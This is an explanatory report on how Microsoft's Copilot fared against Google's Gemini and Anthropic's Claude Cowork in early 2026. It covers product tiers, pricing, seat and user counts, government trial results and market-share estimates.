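# Competition for Microsoft Copilot from Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Cowork in early 2026

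## What Copilot is and how Microsoft sells it

Copilot is Microsoft's name for its AI assistants, which answer questions, summarize documents and draft text on the web and inside its own programs. On its January earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported more than 450 million paid business seats, or single-user licences, for Microsoft 365, its subscription bundle of Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook, Teams and related services. It had sold its workplace Copilot for only 15 million of those seats. Meanwhile, Google's chatbot Gemini and Claude Cowork, a program for office work from the AI company Anthropic, were drawing attention. Reuters' *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push* (2026), published in March on the day of the reorganization, described both as risks to Microsoft's AI business and to its software more broadly.

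### The products that share the name

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several products, and it publishes a guide for customers who are not sure which one is on their computer. Three of these products matter most for the competition in early 2026.

| Product | Who uses it | Who pays | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Copilot app | Individuals, mainly for personal tasks | Nobody, for the basic version; subscribers to Microsoft 365 plans for individuals get higher limits | The web and whatever the user uploads |
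| Copilot Chat | Employees of organizations that subscribe to Microsoft 365 | The employer, through the subscription it already has; some agents cost extra | The web, uploaded files and the document open on the screen |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Employees to whom the employer assigns a licence | The employer, at a list price of $30 per user per month on top of Microsoft 365 | All of the above, plus the mail, files, chats and meetings that the employee has permission to open |

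GitHub Copilot, a fourth product, helps programmers write code. It had 4.7 million paying subscribers in January 2026, who are not counted in the 15 million. Separate teams developed the consumer and business products until March 2026, according to UC Today's *Microsoft Overhauls Copilot Leadership to Drive Enterprise Adoption*. Microsoft began merging the two apps only in August, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft begins unified Copilot app rollout*, and the merged app still keeps work data and personal data separate.

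Microsoft has sold Copilot in tiers since its launch. In September 2023 it announced a free assistant in Windows, a web chatbot with extra data protection that came with the larger business subscriptions, and Microsoft 365 Copilot at $30 per user per month (Microsoft, 2023). More than 160 million people already had access to the chatbot, then called Bing Chat Enterprise. Microsoft 365 Copilot went on general sale to large organizations on 1 November 2023. Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot GA* (2023) noted that it was an add-on, not included in E3 or E5, two of the main Microsoft 365 plans for business, and that buyers had to commit for a year. A company with 10,000 employees would have paid $3.6 million a year at list price to give everyone access.

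The paid add-on therefore competes first with Copilot Chat, which the customer already has. Copilot Chat will summarize a contract if the employee uploads it. Since the autumn of 2025 it has also worked in a side panel in Word, Excel and other programs, where it can use the open document without an upload. According to Microsoft's comparison of the two products, the add-on finds the organization's material by itself, can edit inside the Office programs, and gives its users priority when capacity is short. It also gives full access to more elaborate tools such as Researcher, which compiles reports from many sources. For a simple request, though, much of the benefit of the $30 add-on is that users don't have to find and provide the documents themselves.

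Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*, interprets Copilot Chat as an attempt to show Office users the value of Copilot, and doubts that it has led to mass upgrades. By April 2026 Microsoft had reduced what some of these users get for free. Microsoft's *What Copilot license do I have* lists a type of work account that includes Copilot Chat but not Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint or OneNote.

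### How Microsoft 365 Copilot answers a request

An employee returning from a week's leave might open Outlook and ask Copilot to summarize the emails about a supplier contract and list what needs doing before the afternoon's meeting. Copilot uses a large language model, an AI system that generates text in reply to text. Training gave the model a broad command of language and general facts, but no information about this contract.

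Copilot therefore starts with a search. Microsoft calls this step grounding and says that Copilot queries Microsoft Graph, the service that gives programs access to an organization's mail, files, calendars and chats. Here the search might return the email thread, the latest draft of the contract and the calendar entry for the meeting. Copilot adds this material to the employee's request and sends both to the language model. The model writes a summary and a list of tasks, which Copilot displays in Outlook. Microsoft now markets the layer that supplies this context as Work IQ, and users can switch it off with a button.

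The search uses the employee's own permissions. If the legal department keeps its negotiating notes in a folder the employee cannot open, Copilot cannot retrieve them for that employee, but a lawyer who typed the same request might get a different answer. This safeguard depends on permissions being set correctly, because Copilot can also retrieve a salary list that somebody once shared with the entire company.

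This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. Practical 365's *Deep Dive into Copilot for Microsoft 365* contrasts it with fine-tuning, which would mean training a model further on a customer's documents. Fine-tuning is expensive, and it makes permissions hard to enforce because a model trained on everyone's files could reproduce them for anyone.

Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* warns that Copilot may give a more general answer if its search finds nothing relevant. The answer may also be out of date if the user points Copilot at an old version of a file, so the employee in the example could receive a fluent summary of the wrong draft. Microsoft advises users to check the sources before they act on a reply, which uses up some of the time the summary saved.

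Because the model receives its material with each request, Microsoft can switch models without changing most of the rest of Copilot. For almost two years after the launch, Copilot relied on models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and a long-standing Microsoft partner, starting with GPT-4. In September 2025, Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude models as an alternative in Researcher and in Copilot Studio, a tool customers use to build their own agents (Microsoft, 2025). Customers had to opt in, and the Claude models ran outside Microsoft's environment, under Anthropic's terms.

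Microsoft and Anthropic began working much more closely on 7 January 2026, when Anthropic became a subprocessor, a contractor that handles customers' data under Microsoft's oversight. Microsoft also began gradually turning on the Claude models by default for most business customers. In the European Union, the United Kingdom and the countries of the European Free Trade Association, the models stayed off unless an administrator turned them on, and they were not available in government clouds. Foley attributes the change to Microsoft's wish to give users more choice and depend less on OpenAI. On 12 January Anthropic released Claude Cowork, which made it a competitor to Microsoft as well as a supplier.

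### Assistants and agents

The employee got text in Outlook, but somebody still had to correct the delivery dates in the draft, write to the supplier and file the new version. An assistant in this sense provides answers and leaves the work to the person. An AI agent plans a series of steps and carries them out with tools such as a browser, a spreadsheet or a mail program, adjusting the plan as results come in. Kahn (2026), in *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic’s AI*, reported on Microsoft's own agent product, Copilot Cowork. According to Dawn's *Microsoft launches AI agent with pay-as-you-go pricing* (2026), such an agent can work alone for several hours, and Microsoft says one customer used Copilot Cowork to compare nearly 4,000 documents.

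Microsoft uses the word "agent" for different kinds of product, including Researcher and the help-desk programs that customers build in Copilot Studio. In the autumn of 2025 it also introduced Agent Mode, which turns a single prompt into a Word document, a spreadsheet or a presentation and then revises it with the user. Some of these products do work in several steps, so Microsoft already had agents when Claude Cowork appeared. But it did not announce Copilot Cowork, to which a user could hand a whole office assignment, until two months later.

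In early 2026 Microsoft sold Microsoft 365 Copilot for a fixed fee per user, so an employee who asked a hundred questions a day cost the employer the same as one who asked none. This pricing works for the seller as long as even heavy users are fairly cheap to serve, but an agent that runs for hours costs more to serve. When Copilot Cowork went on general sale in June 2026, Microsoft charged for the computing power each task used, on top of the per-user fee. Charles Lamanna, the executive responsible, explained that there was "not one overarching user license that makes sense".

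The charges can be large compared with the old fee. In *Meter Made*, Shelton (2026) describes a demonstration that November by Judson Althoff, the head of Microsoft's commercial business, who had used Copilot to help prepare a conference talk. Two hours of work cost about $100, more than three months of a $30 seat. Everyday questions and summaries were still included in the seat price.

### Seats, users and revenue

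Suppose a firm buys 1,000 seats. In a given month, 600 of its employees open Copilot at least once, and on a typical day 150 do. Microsoft can report 1,000 paid seats, 600 monthly active users or 150 daily active users, and at list price it earns $30,000 that month. If all the employees stopped using Copilot, the number of paid seats and the revenue would stay the same until the contract came up for renewal.

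A seat count therefore measures what employers have bought. Dividing it by the number of paid Microsoft 365 business seats gives the paid share, which measures how widely Microsoft has sold Copilot to its existing customers. The seat count excludes consumer subscribers, as Foley points out, and everyone who uses Copilot Chat without the add-on. Microsoft said the number of these Copilot Chat users was "multiples more" than the 15 million seats but gave no figure.

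Counts of active users need more care, because they often mix products and require so little activity. For agents, Microsoft counts a user as active if they send a prompt and receive a response, whether or not the agent finishes a task. On its October earnings call, Microsoft (2025) announced 150 million monthly active users for its family of Copilots, which included coding, security, science, health and consumer products as well as office work. The 15 million seats cover a different set of products, so the two figures do not show that one user in ten was paying.

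In January, Microsoft said that Microsoft 365 Copilot had ten times as many daily active users as a year before, and the consumer app nearly three times as many, but it did not say how many users either product had. The tenfold growth could have started from 50,000 people or from a million. Customers can see adoption and retention among their own staff in Microsoft's usage reports, so the company has the data to publish a total.

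Revenue would be stronger evidence than either measure, but Microsoft discloses the least about it. The company includes Copilot's revenue in Microsoft 365 commercial cloud revenue, which grew 17% in the last quarter of 2025. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, named Copilot and the E5 plan as the leading causes of growth in revenue per user, but did not say how much each contributed. Outsiders can multiply the number of seats by $30, but the result is at best an upper limit because, Foley reports, Microsoft had recently been discounting the product.

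All these figures follow Microsoft's fiscal calendar, in which fiscal year 2026 ran from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. Its second quarter covered October to December 2025, its third covered January to March 2026, and the first quarter of fiscal 2027 covered July to September 2026. The results Microsoft presented on 28 January 2026 cover the quarter that ended on 31 December, twelve days before Claude Cowork came out, so they could reflect competition from Gemini but not from Cowork.

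## How many customers paid for Copilot by January 2026

On 28 January 2026, Microsoft told investors that Microsoft 365 Copilot had 15 million paid seats. It was the first time the company had disclosed the number, almost 27 months after the product went on general sale. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said seat additions were a record for a quarter, up more than 160% on the year before. Daily users had increased tenfold, the average user had twice as many conversations with Copilot, and the number of customers with more than 35,000 seats had tripled. Nadella named seven organizations that had each bought more than 35,000 seats, including NASA, the bank ING and the University of Manchester. The advertising group Publicis had bought more than 95,000, for nearly all its employees.

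The 15 million paid Copilot seats were 3.3% of the 450 million paid Microsoft 365 business seats. This share probably understates Copilot's reach among people who work at a desk, because the 450 million include seats for frontline workers, such as shop and warehouse staff, whose employers have less reason to buy them an office assistant. Hood said that frontline plans and plans for small and medium businesses had contributed most of the growth in Microsoft 365 seats, but Microsoft gave no breakdown from which to calculate a separate figure for office staff.

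None of the seven analysts who asked questions on the call mentioned the seat count. They asked about capital spending, data centers and OpenAI, and Microsoft's shares fell about 6% in after-hours trading, according to Windows Central's *Satya Nadella says Microsoft's Copilot AI is seeing massive use*.

### What the seats were worth

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (2026) calculates that 15 million seats would bring in $5.4 billion a year at the list price of $30 per seat a month. That would be $1.35 billion a quarter, or about 4% of the $34.1 billion in quarterly revenue from the segment that contains Microsoft 365, LinkedIn and the Dynamics business programs. Microsoft's capital spending in the same quarter was $37.5 billion, although much of that went on computing power for other companies to rent.

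Copilot's actual revenue was lower because of the discounts, whose size Foley does not give. If they averaged a quarter of the list price, for example, the annual total would be about $4 billion. Microsoft had also earned only a few weeks' fees from seats sold in December by the end of the quarter.

### How the share stayed low while sales grew fast

Nadella's 160% figure referred to seat additions. Taken literally, it means Microsoft added 2.6 times as many seats in the quarter as in the same quarter a year before, which isn't enough to calculate the earlier total. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros instead reads the figure as growth in total seats. In that case, Microsoft had about 5.8 million seats a year earlier, and the paid share rose from roughly 1.4% to 3.3%.

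Copilot started with few paying customers. In 2024 the technology writer Siegler quoted equity analysts who put the paid share between 0.1% and 1%, or 400,000 to 4 million seats.

Many organizations had bought Copilot, but usually for a small part of their staff. Microsoft told investors in autumn 2024 that 70% of the Fortune 500 had adopted it. Lighthouse, which sells help with managing corporate information, points out that Microsoft did not say how widely. A company with 40,000 employees would count as an adopter if it had 400 licences, enough for 1% of its staff.

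Surveys of technology managers by the research firm Gartner suggest that this was common. In Gartner's *Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024), 60% of respondents were running pilots, and only 6% had finished one and were moving to a large deployment. Moore (2025), in *Gartner*, reported on a conference talk by the firm's analyst Dan Wilson about a survey of 187 managers, of whom 40% were piloting Copilot and another 19% planned to. Of those that had finished their pilots, 5% were moving to a larger deployment that year. Forrester's *The Copilot Reality Check* describes a medium-sized Australian bank that tested Copilot with a few hundred licences to assess its cost and whether the bank's data was ready. If a customer like this expands from 400 seats to 4,000, Microsoft can report rapid growth even though most of the customer's employees still have no seat.

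### How many of the seats were in use

Nadella gave no total when he reported the tenfold growth in daily users. He had also given none in January 2025, when he said that daily users had more than doubled in a quarter, according to remarks quoted in BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On the 2026 call, Microsoft also did not say what proportion of paid seats were active or how many customers renewed. It did report that Purview, its compliance service, had audited 24 billion Copilot interactions in the quarter. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros calls the figure meaningless because Purview logs every Copilot interaction, so the total is weak evidence about the people with paid seats.

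In February *The Wall Street Journal* cited research by the bank Citi that found only 10% of paid seats were in use. Microsoft disputed this and said most were in use, according to TechFinitive's *Microsoft is pushing Copilot AI hard; figures suggest users are less convinced*. Part of the disagreement may come from the definition of use. Wilson told the Gartner conference that Microsoft's reporting tool by default counts one use in 28 days as adoption. Wilson would want one use a day before considering the licence worth its cost.

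Two government trials offer some evidence from outside Microsoft on how often employees use Copilot. The UK's Department for Business and Trade gave 1,000 licences to staff from October to December 2024, about 70% of them to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen employees. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), used data from Microsoft's dashboard and found that 64% of these employees used Copilot in an average week and 30% on an average working day. They averaged just over one Copilot action per working day. The Australian Government's *Evaluation findings* reported similar daily use, at one in three, in a separate trial.

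*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (UK Department for Work and Pensions, 2026) gives a higher figure, with 65% of survey respondents saying they used Copilot daily. However, this use was self-reported, about half the licence holders answered, and all of them had volunteered or been put forward by colleagues. The dashboard figures are more reliable. If Citi meant daily use, its 10% is a third of what the business department recorded. If it meant any use within a month, the two figures are hard to reconcile, even allowing for volunteers being more enthusiastic.

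Investors would have learned little from a renewal rate at this stage. If the total number of seats did grow by 160%, more than nine million of the 15 million were less than a year old. Customers who had committed to those seats for a year or longer had not yet had to decide whether to renew.

### Price and return

Holmes's *Microsoft Customers Pause on Office AI Assistant Due to Budgets, Bugs* described a lukewarm response to Copilot from early customers because of its cost and performance. The later discounts suggest that some buyers still thought $30 was too much.

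Yet the price looks low for the time employees say they save. The work and pensions department compared 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 colleagues who had no licence, adjusting for differences such as job, grade and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. Over 20 working days that is more than six hours, so each hour saved costs less than $5.

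The 19-minute estimate is uncertain because the department did not assign licences at random, had no measurements from before the trial and relied on self-reports. People can overstate the time they save. When the department asked users directly, 63% said they saved at least half an hour a day, well above the estimate from the comparison with non-users. The UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, a trial with 20,000 licences across 12 organizations, reported savings of 26 minutes a day but had no comparison group.

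Even if Copilot saves time, the saving may not show up in an employer's accounts. Of the users who saved time, 89% used it for other work, which may be valuable but does not reduce any budget. The business department found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity, though it had collected little data on this. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement in the work of those who had it.

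Managers gave Gartner similar answers. Nearly half of the 127 respondents who had piloted or rolled out Copilot chose the rating "Some value, shows promise", and Wilson said it was still "quite challenging" to find a return that justified full deployment. Wilson also suggested cheaper alternatives for employees with narrow needs, such as Teams Premium for meeting summaries or the free Copilot Chat. Meeting notes were the most common use in the business department's trial, at 16% of the 1,424 uses staff recorded in diaries. If some employees want little else, their employer has a reason not to buy them the full product.

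### The quality of the answers

The business department also watched a few employees do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. An analyst scored the results without knowing which were produced with Copilot.

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
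| Making PowerPoint slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analyzing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Only 11 people took part across all four tasks, so differences in skill could explain much of this. But staff at the work and pensions department also found Copilot weak in Excel and, to a lesser extent, PowerPoint. In the business department's diaries, users were satisfied with 54% of their attempts at presentations, compared with an average of 80% across all kinds of task. Copilot was good at condensing and rewriting text, but much less useful for the spreadsheets and slides that take up a large part of many office jobs.

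Accuracy was another problem. Twenty-two percent of the diary respondents had seen Copilot present false or misleading information as fact. *Platform vs. Point Solution* (Sneider, 2026) reports that Copilot's net promoter score for accuracy was −19.8 in a much larger survey by the research firm Recon Analytics. This score is the percentage of people who give a very high rating minus the percentage who give a low one, so a negative score means that low ratings outnumbered very high ones.

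Poor answers may explain why some employees stopped using Copilot, but most people in the trials liked it. In the business department 72% were satisfied with it, and 86% of the Australian participants wanted to keep it. The trials are also dated, because both UK departments had finished theirs by March 2025, before Microsoft introduced Agent Mode or added the Claude models.

### Data permissions and product names

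A company with loose file permissions has to fix them before it can safely assign Copilot licences. In *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, Tony Redmond (2026) calls the lack of guardrails at Copilot's launch "staggering" and recalls how freely Copilot searched SharePoint, where many organizations keep shared files.

Wilson said that reducing these risks took "significantly greater" effort than most organizations had planned for. Some limited Copilot to trusted users in low-risk jobs, which held down the number of seats. Others moved to the more expensive E5 plan or bought extra security tools, so each seat really cost them more than $30. Lighthouse cites a Gartner report from January 2025 in which 47% of IT leaders had little or no confidence that they could manage Copilot's security and access risks. Lighthouse sells services to address this problem, so it has an interest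 in the finding, but Gartner's *The State of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024) had already reported that security work was taking more effort than customers expected.

The evidence that Copilot's many product names hurt sales is thinner. Employees in the business department's trial had access to both Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, and some who tried to follow the rules on sensitive information confused the two. Many of those who were unsure became overly cautious and used Copilot less. This finding comes from a small set of interviews and concerns people who already had a licence. A manager who could not tell the two products apart might hesitate to pay for one, but neither the trials nor the Gartner surveys measured this.

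### Employees' preference for other tools

Recon Analytics surveyed more than 150,000 people between July 2025 and January 2026. Sneider reports that when employees had a choice, 18% picked Copilot and 76% picked ChatGPT. According to TechFinitive, the share of paying AI subscribers who used Copilot as their main chatbot fell from nearly 19% to 12% over those months, while Gemini's share rose three percentage points.

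Microsoft added seats at a record rate during part of the same period. Both can be true if paid subscriptions to other chatbots grew faster, or if people came to prefer another tool while their employers kept paying for their Copilot seats.

Google (2026) published a survey comparing Gemini and Copilot at work, which it commissioned from the research firm Hypothesis Group. Because Google sells Gemini, the survey deserves less weight than research by organizations that sell nothing in this market.

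Greg DeMichillie, an analyst at Foley's firm, compared Copilot with ChatGPT, which had about 35 million paying users in the summer of 2025 and no office suite to attract them. He concluded that "Office isn't much of an advantage" in persuading people to pay for AI. But most of those users were consumers, who can subscribe on impulse and have no company permissions to sort out first.

### Microsoft's reply

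Microsoft instead compared Copilot with its rivals' business products. It told TechFinitive that OpenAI had 7 million workplace seats for ChatGPT and Google had about 8 million for Gemini, each roughly half of Copilot's 15 million. It also said Anthropic had 300,000 business customers, each of which could have many users. On these figures, Microsoft led the market for workplace seats, even though it had sold Copilot to few of its own customers.

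On the earnings call, Nadella said AI was still in its "early innings" and pointed to the record additions and larger deployments. Microsoft told TechFinitive that customers "buy, see value, and rapidly expand". Nadella had given some evidence for this in January 2025, when he said that the customers who bought Copilot in its first quarter on sale had together increased their seats more than tenfold in 18 months. But these were the most eager buyers, and a few very large orders could account for much of the combined increase.

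A shortage of computing power does not explain the low share. Hood said Microsoft had more demand than it could supply, but gave new chips to Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot ahead of its cloud customers. Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, would have grown by more than 40% instead of 39% if it had received all the chips that arrived in the previous two quarters.

Gartner's *Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents* (2026) describes Copilot as the "assistant of choice for many" enterprises but says wide adoption is not guaranteed. Sales continued to grow quickly, and Copilot had more than 30 million paid seats by late July, according to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft 365 Copilot supera i 30 milioni di licenze a pagamento*.

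## Google's Gemini and the contest for everyday users

Microsoft had sold more workplace seats than its rivals by January 2026, but few people opened Copilot when they could choose their own chatbot. Far more used Gemini, a name Google gives to a family of AI models, the chatbot that runs on them and AI features in its other products. In March, Reuters wrote of a "strong reception" for Gemini. By then Google had released a new model, Gemini 3, that impressed testers and alarmed at least one competitor, and the chatbot had gained about 100 million monthly users since the autumn.

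### The reception of Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 in mid-November 2025, according to Business Chief's *How CEO Sundar Pichai Is Strengthening Google Around AI*. The model outperformed its competitors on benchmarks, and OpenAI responded by declaring a "code red", according to IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet's 2026 capex forecast soars*.

Pichai (2026), the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in February's *Q4 earnings call* that Google led the text, vision and image-to-video rankings of LMArena. On that website, people compare two models' answers without knowing which model produced which. Their votes show which answers they like, but are weaker evidence about office work, where an assistant also has to find the right file and copy the right number out of it.

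Pichai also said that customers had adopted Gemini 3 faster than any earlier Google model, and that Gemini 3 Pro processed three times as many tokens a day as its predecessor. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, so this figure measures the volume of text rather than the number of users. A model that reasons at greater length uses more tokens to answer the same question.

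Apple agreed to develop the next generation of its AI models with Google, using Gemini technology. This decision is harder to discount because Apple could have chosen another supplier, and its own products would suffer if Gemini performed poorly.

### Alphabet's count of monthly users

The Gemini app had more than 650 million monthly active users when Alphabet reported its results in October 2025 (Pichai, 2025). (The headline of PYMNTS's *Pichai Says Gemini App Has 650 Million Downloads* has "downloads" where it should have "monthly active users", but the article is correct.) The figure was more than 750 million in February 2026 and 950 million in July, according to *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026).

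The app therefore grew by about 46% in nine months. Gemini 3 can explain only part of this growth, because PYMNTS reports that queries in the app tripled between the second and third quarters of 2025, before Google released the model.

These are Alphabet's own numbers and, like Microsoft's monthly counts, they include people who opened the app only once. In July Pichai said daily users had tripled in a year but gave no total, just as Nadella had given none for Copilot in January. The only figures for daily use are outside estimates.

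### Daily users of the apps

The app analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had 440 million daily active users in February 2026, Gemini had 82 million and Microsoft's Copilot app had 6 million. These estimates, the best known, appeared on 17 March in Jordan Novet's CNBC report on the reorganization of the Copilot teams. Siegler quotes the passage in *Microsoft Adds More Copilots to Help Copilot Copilot*.

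UC Today's *Copilot’s Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams* cites both the 6 million figure and Nadella's statement in January that daily users of the consumer app had nearly tripled in a year. If both count the same thing, the app had a little over 2 million daily users a year earlier, so it could nearly triple and still have far fewer users than Gemini.

Outside estimates can be far off. The research firm Similarweb put ChatGPT's daily app users at 250.5 million for 2 March, little more than half of Sensor Tower's figure for February, according to *Claude’s consumer growth surge continues after Pentagon deal debacle*. But even if Sensor Tower's figure was double the true number for Gemini and half the true number for Copilot, Gemini would still have had more than three times as many users as Copilot.

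Anthropic's Claude also passed Copilot that month, with 9 million daily users by mid-March to Copilot's 6 million, according to Sensor Tower estimates. CNBC linked Claude's media attention to Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and lost its Pentagon contract on Friday 27 February. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States the next day. Some ChatGPT users were calling for a boycott because OpenAI had signed its own Pentagon deal. Gemini was fourth on Apple's App Store the following Monday (Fortune, 2026).

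The timing supports CNBC's explanation. Similarweb estimates that Claude's daily users rose from about 4 million at the start of the year to 5 million in early February and 11.3 million on 2 March. Claude Cowork had been out since January, but most of the increase came in the weeks of the dispute. People who joined for political reasons may not stay, and Microsoft can learn little from them about what office workers want from an assistant.

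### Why Comscore's figures look so different

The audience research company Comscore measured a much smaller lead for Gemini over Copilot than Sensor Tower did, about 2 to 1 rather than about 14 to 1. In a ranking of consumer chatbots released on 18 May, Comscore (2026) counted 10.66 million US desktop visitors to Gemini in March and 5.02 million to Copilot.

Sensor Tower counts people who open an app on a given day, and its figures must cover many countries, since 440 million is more than the population of the United States. Comscore counts people in the United States who visit on a computer at least once during the month. Someone who tries Copilot once in March therefore adds one visitor to Comscore's total but appears in the daily count on only one of 31 days. PPC Land also notes that Comscore's ranking leaves out phones and companies' own deployments. The omission of phones matters most,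 because Google can promote Gemini on Android, while Microsoft is strongest on Windows PCs.

Comscore's other releases make the comparison less certain. On 2 June, Comscore (2026) published another set of desktop figures for March, with Copilot ahead of Gemini by 44 million visitors to 30 million. Copilot also led on desktop in December, while Gemini led on phones, according to Comscore's *AI Assistants Head into 2026 on a High Note* (2026).

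| Count | Period | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor Tower, daily app users | February 2026 | 440m | 82m | 6m | 9m (March) |
| Comscore, US mobile visitors in the month | December 2025 | 34.5m | 12.8m | 10.6m | not listed |
| Comscore, US desktop visitors in the month | December 2025 | 56.4m | 12.3m | 33.4m | 1.1m |
| Comscore, US desktop visitors, May ranking | March 2026 | 33.86m | 10.66m | 5.02m | 2.66m |
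| Comscore, desktop visitors, June report | March 2026 | 87m | 30m | 44m | not given |

Neither release for March explains the discrepancy. The June figure is 2.6 times the May figure for ChatGPT, 2.8 times for Gemini and almost nine times for Copilot, so random error is an unlikely cause. The June count may include more of the places where people encounter Copilot on a PC, such as Windows, the Edge browser or Bing search. If so, many people come across Copilot while doing something else, and far fewer seek it out. Sensor Tower's daily count is the better measure of habitual use, although it excludes anyone who uses Copilot only in a browser.

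The December figures show the trend better because Comscore compared them with its own figures from a year earlier. Copilot's mobile audience had more than tripled, a gain of about 7.5 million visitors, which fits Nadella's claim about the consumer app. But on computers, where Microsoft had its greatest advantage, Copilot's audience had fallen by 28%, or about 13 million visitors. Gemini's desktop audience grew more than sevenfold over the same period.

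People who did use Copilot had longer conversations with it. Comscore found an average of 7.1 prompts per conversation in March, compared with 4.9 for ChatGPT and 4.6 for Gemini. MediaPost's *Comscore Releases First Ever Share Data For AI* suggests that Microsoft presents Copilot as a collaborator, while the others are more like answer engines. It also considers the opposite interpretation, that the best chatbot is the one that needs the fewest prompts, but Comscore's data can't establish which is right.

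People can start using Gemini without leaving Copilot. The visitor numbers for the seven chatbots in Comscore's May ranking add up to 54.6 million, but only 44.4 million different people visited them, so many must have used more than one.

### How Google reaches its users

Google can show Gemini to people who weren't looking for a chatbot. It offers the assistant on Android phones, including those made by partners such as Samsung, and has added AI features to Gmail. In January 2026 it enabled its Chrome browser to carry out tasks on websites. Google Search uses Gemini models to write summaries above its results and to run AI Mode, where users can ask follow-up questions. Pichai said AI Mode had more than 1 billion monthly users by July, and gave a separate figure of 950 million for the Gemini app.

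The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth* cites Similarweb figures in which Gemini's share of visits to AI chatbot websites rose from 6% to about 25% in a year, while ChatGPT's fell from 77% to 57%. The Decoder thinks the likely cause is Google's promotion of Gemini on Android, including notifications that lead people from a search into a Gemini chat. ChatGPT's market share fell below 50% for the first time in June, though it still had more than a billion monthly users, according to *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026).

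Distribution alone cannot explain the gap with Copilot, however. Microsoft has Windows, Edge and Bing, and it put an assistant in Windows in 2023. ChatGPT had no operating system or search engine behind it and was still ahead of both companies' assistants. Prominent placement gets people to try a chatbot, but they come back only if the answers are good. By November 2025 Microsoft was also paying for promotion. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Influencers Try to Make Copilot as Cool as ChatGPT* (2025) describes how it recruited popular social media personalities to promote Copilot to young people.

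Gemini's large audience also brought in little money directly. Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026) analyzed app-store data from May 2023 to December 2025 and found that Claude earned 61% more mobile revenue than Gemini with about one twenty-fifth as many users. The data exclude subscriptions bought on the web or through an employer, so they understate what both companies earn. Google can also profit from people who don't pay for Gemini if the app keeps them using Search and other Google services, where the company sells advertising and subscriptions.

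### Gemini in Google Workspace

Google takes a similar approach with employers. Google Workspace, its rival to Microsoft 365, combines Gmail with programs for documents, spreadsheets, presentations and video meetings. Google used to sell Gemini for Workspace as an add-on, much as Microsoft sells Copilot. In January 2025, it added Gemini to the business plans and raised their prices. The price of Business Standard, a plan for small and medium firms, rose from $12 to $14 per user per month on an annual commitment.

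The comparable Microsoft plan, Microsoft 365 Business Standard, cost $12.50 in early 2026 and came with Copilot Chat. The full Copilot usually cost another $30, but since December 2025 Microsoft had also sold a $21 version for organizations with fewer than 300 users. A firm with 100 employees would have paid the following at US list prices.

| What the firm buys for all 100 employees | Per user per month | Per year |
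|---|---|---|
| Workspace Business Standard, including Gemini | $14.00 | $16,800 |
| Microsoft 365 Business Standard, with Copilot Chat only | $12.50 | $15,000 |
| The same Microsoft plan with Copilot at the small-business price | $33.50 | $40,200 |
| The same Microsoft plan with Copilot at $30 | $42.50 | $51,000 |

Giving everyone the full Copilot would cost this firm between 2.4 and 3 times as much as Workspace with Gemini, but few firms did that. If the firm bought Copilot at $21 for only seven employees, it would pay slightly less than it would pay Google, and if it bought it for eight, it would pay slightly more. Microsoft's pricing suits an employer who thinks a few people need the assistant, while Google's suits one who wants everybody to have it or doesn't want to decide who gets it.

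The comparison is rough because the two assistants differ in what they can do and in how much use their plans allow. It also excludes discounts, which both companies can offer.

Workspace customers pay the higher price whether or not their employees use Gemini, so Workspace sales aren't proof that employers want it. By contrast, employers decided separately to buy the 15 million Copilot seats. Google's closest equivalent is Gemini Enterprise, a separate platform for building and running agents that connects to a company's existing systems. Pichai said in February that Google had sold more than 8 million Gemini Enterprise seats to more than 2,800 companies in the four months since its launch, an average of nearly 2,900 seats per company.

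### From everyday use to the workplace

Microsoft's worry was that people who used Gemini at home would want it at work, and that their employers would eventually switch. There is little evidence that this had happened by March 2026. Pichai credited Gemini with helping Workspace win Schwarz Group, a German retail company, and the US Department of Transportation, but he did not say what software they had used before or how many employees would move. Gemini 3 was also less than three months old when he said this. Organizations this large are likely to have started comparing office suites well before it came out, so their employees' use of Gemini at home may have had nothing to do with the choice.

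The number of Microsoft 365 business seats was still growing, however, and Microsoft added a record number of Copilot seats in the same quarter that Google released Gemini 3. This is only moderately reassuring for Microsoft, because many customers were still under contract.

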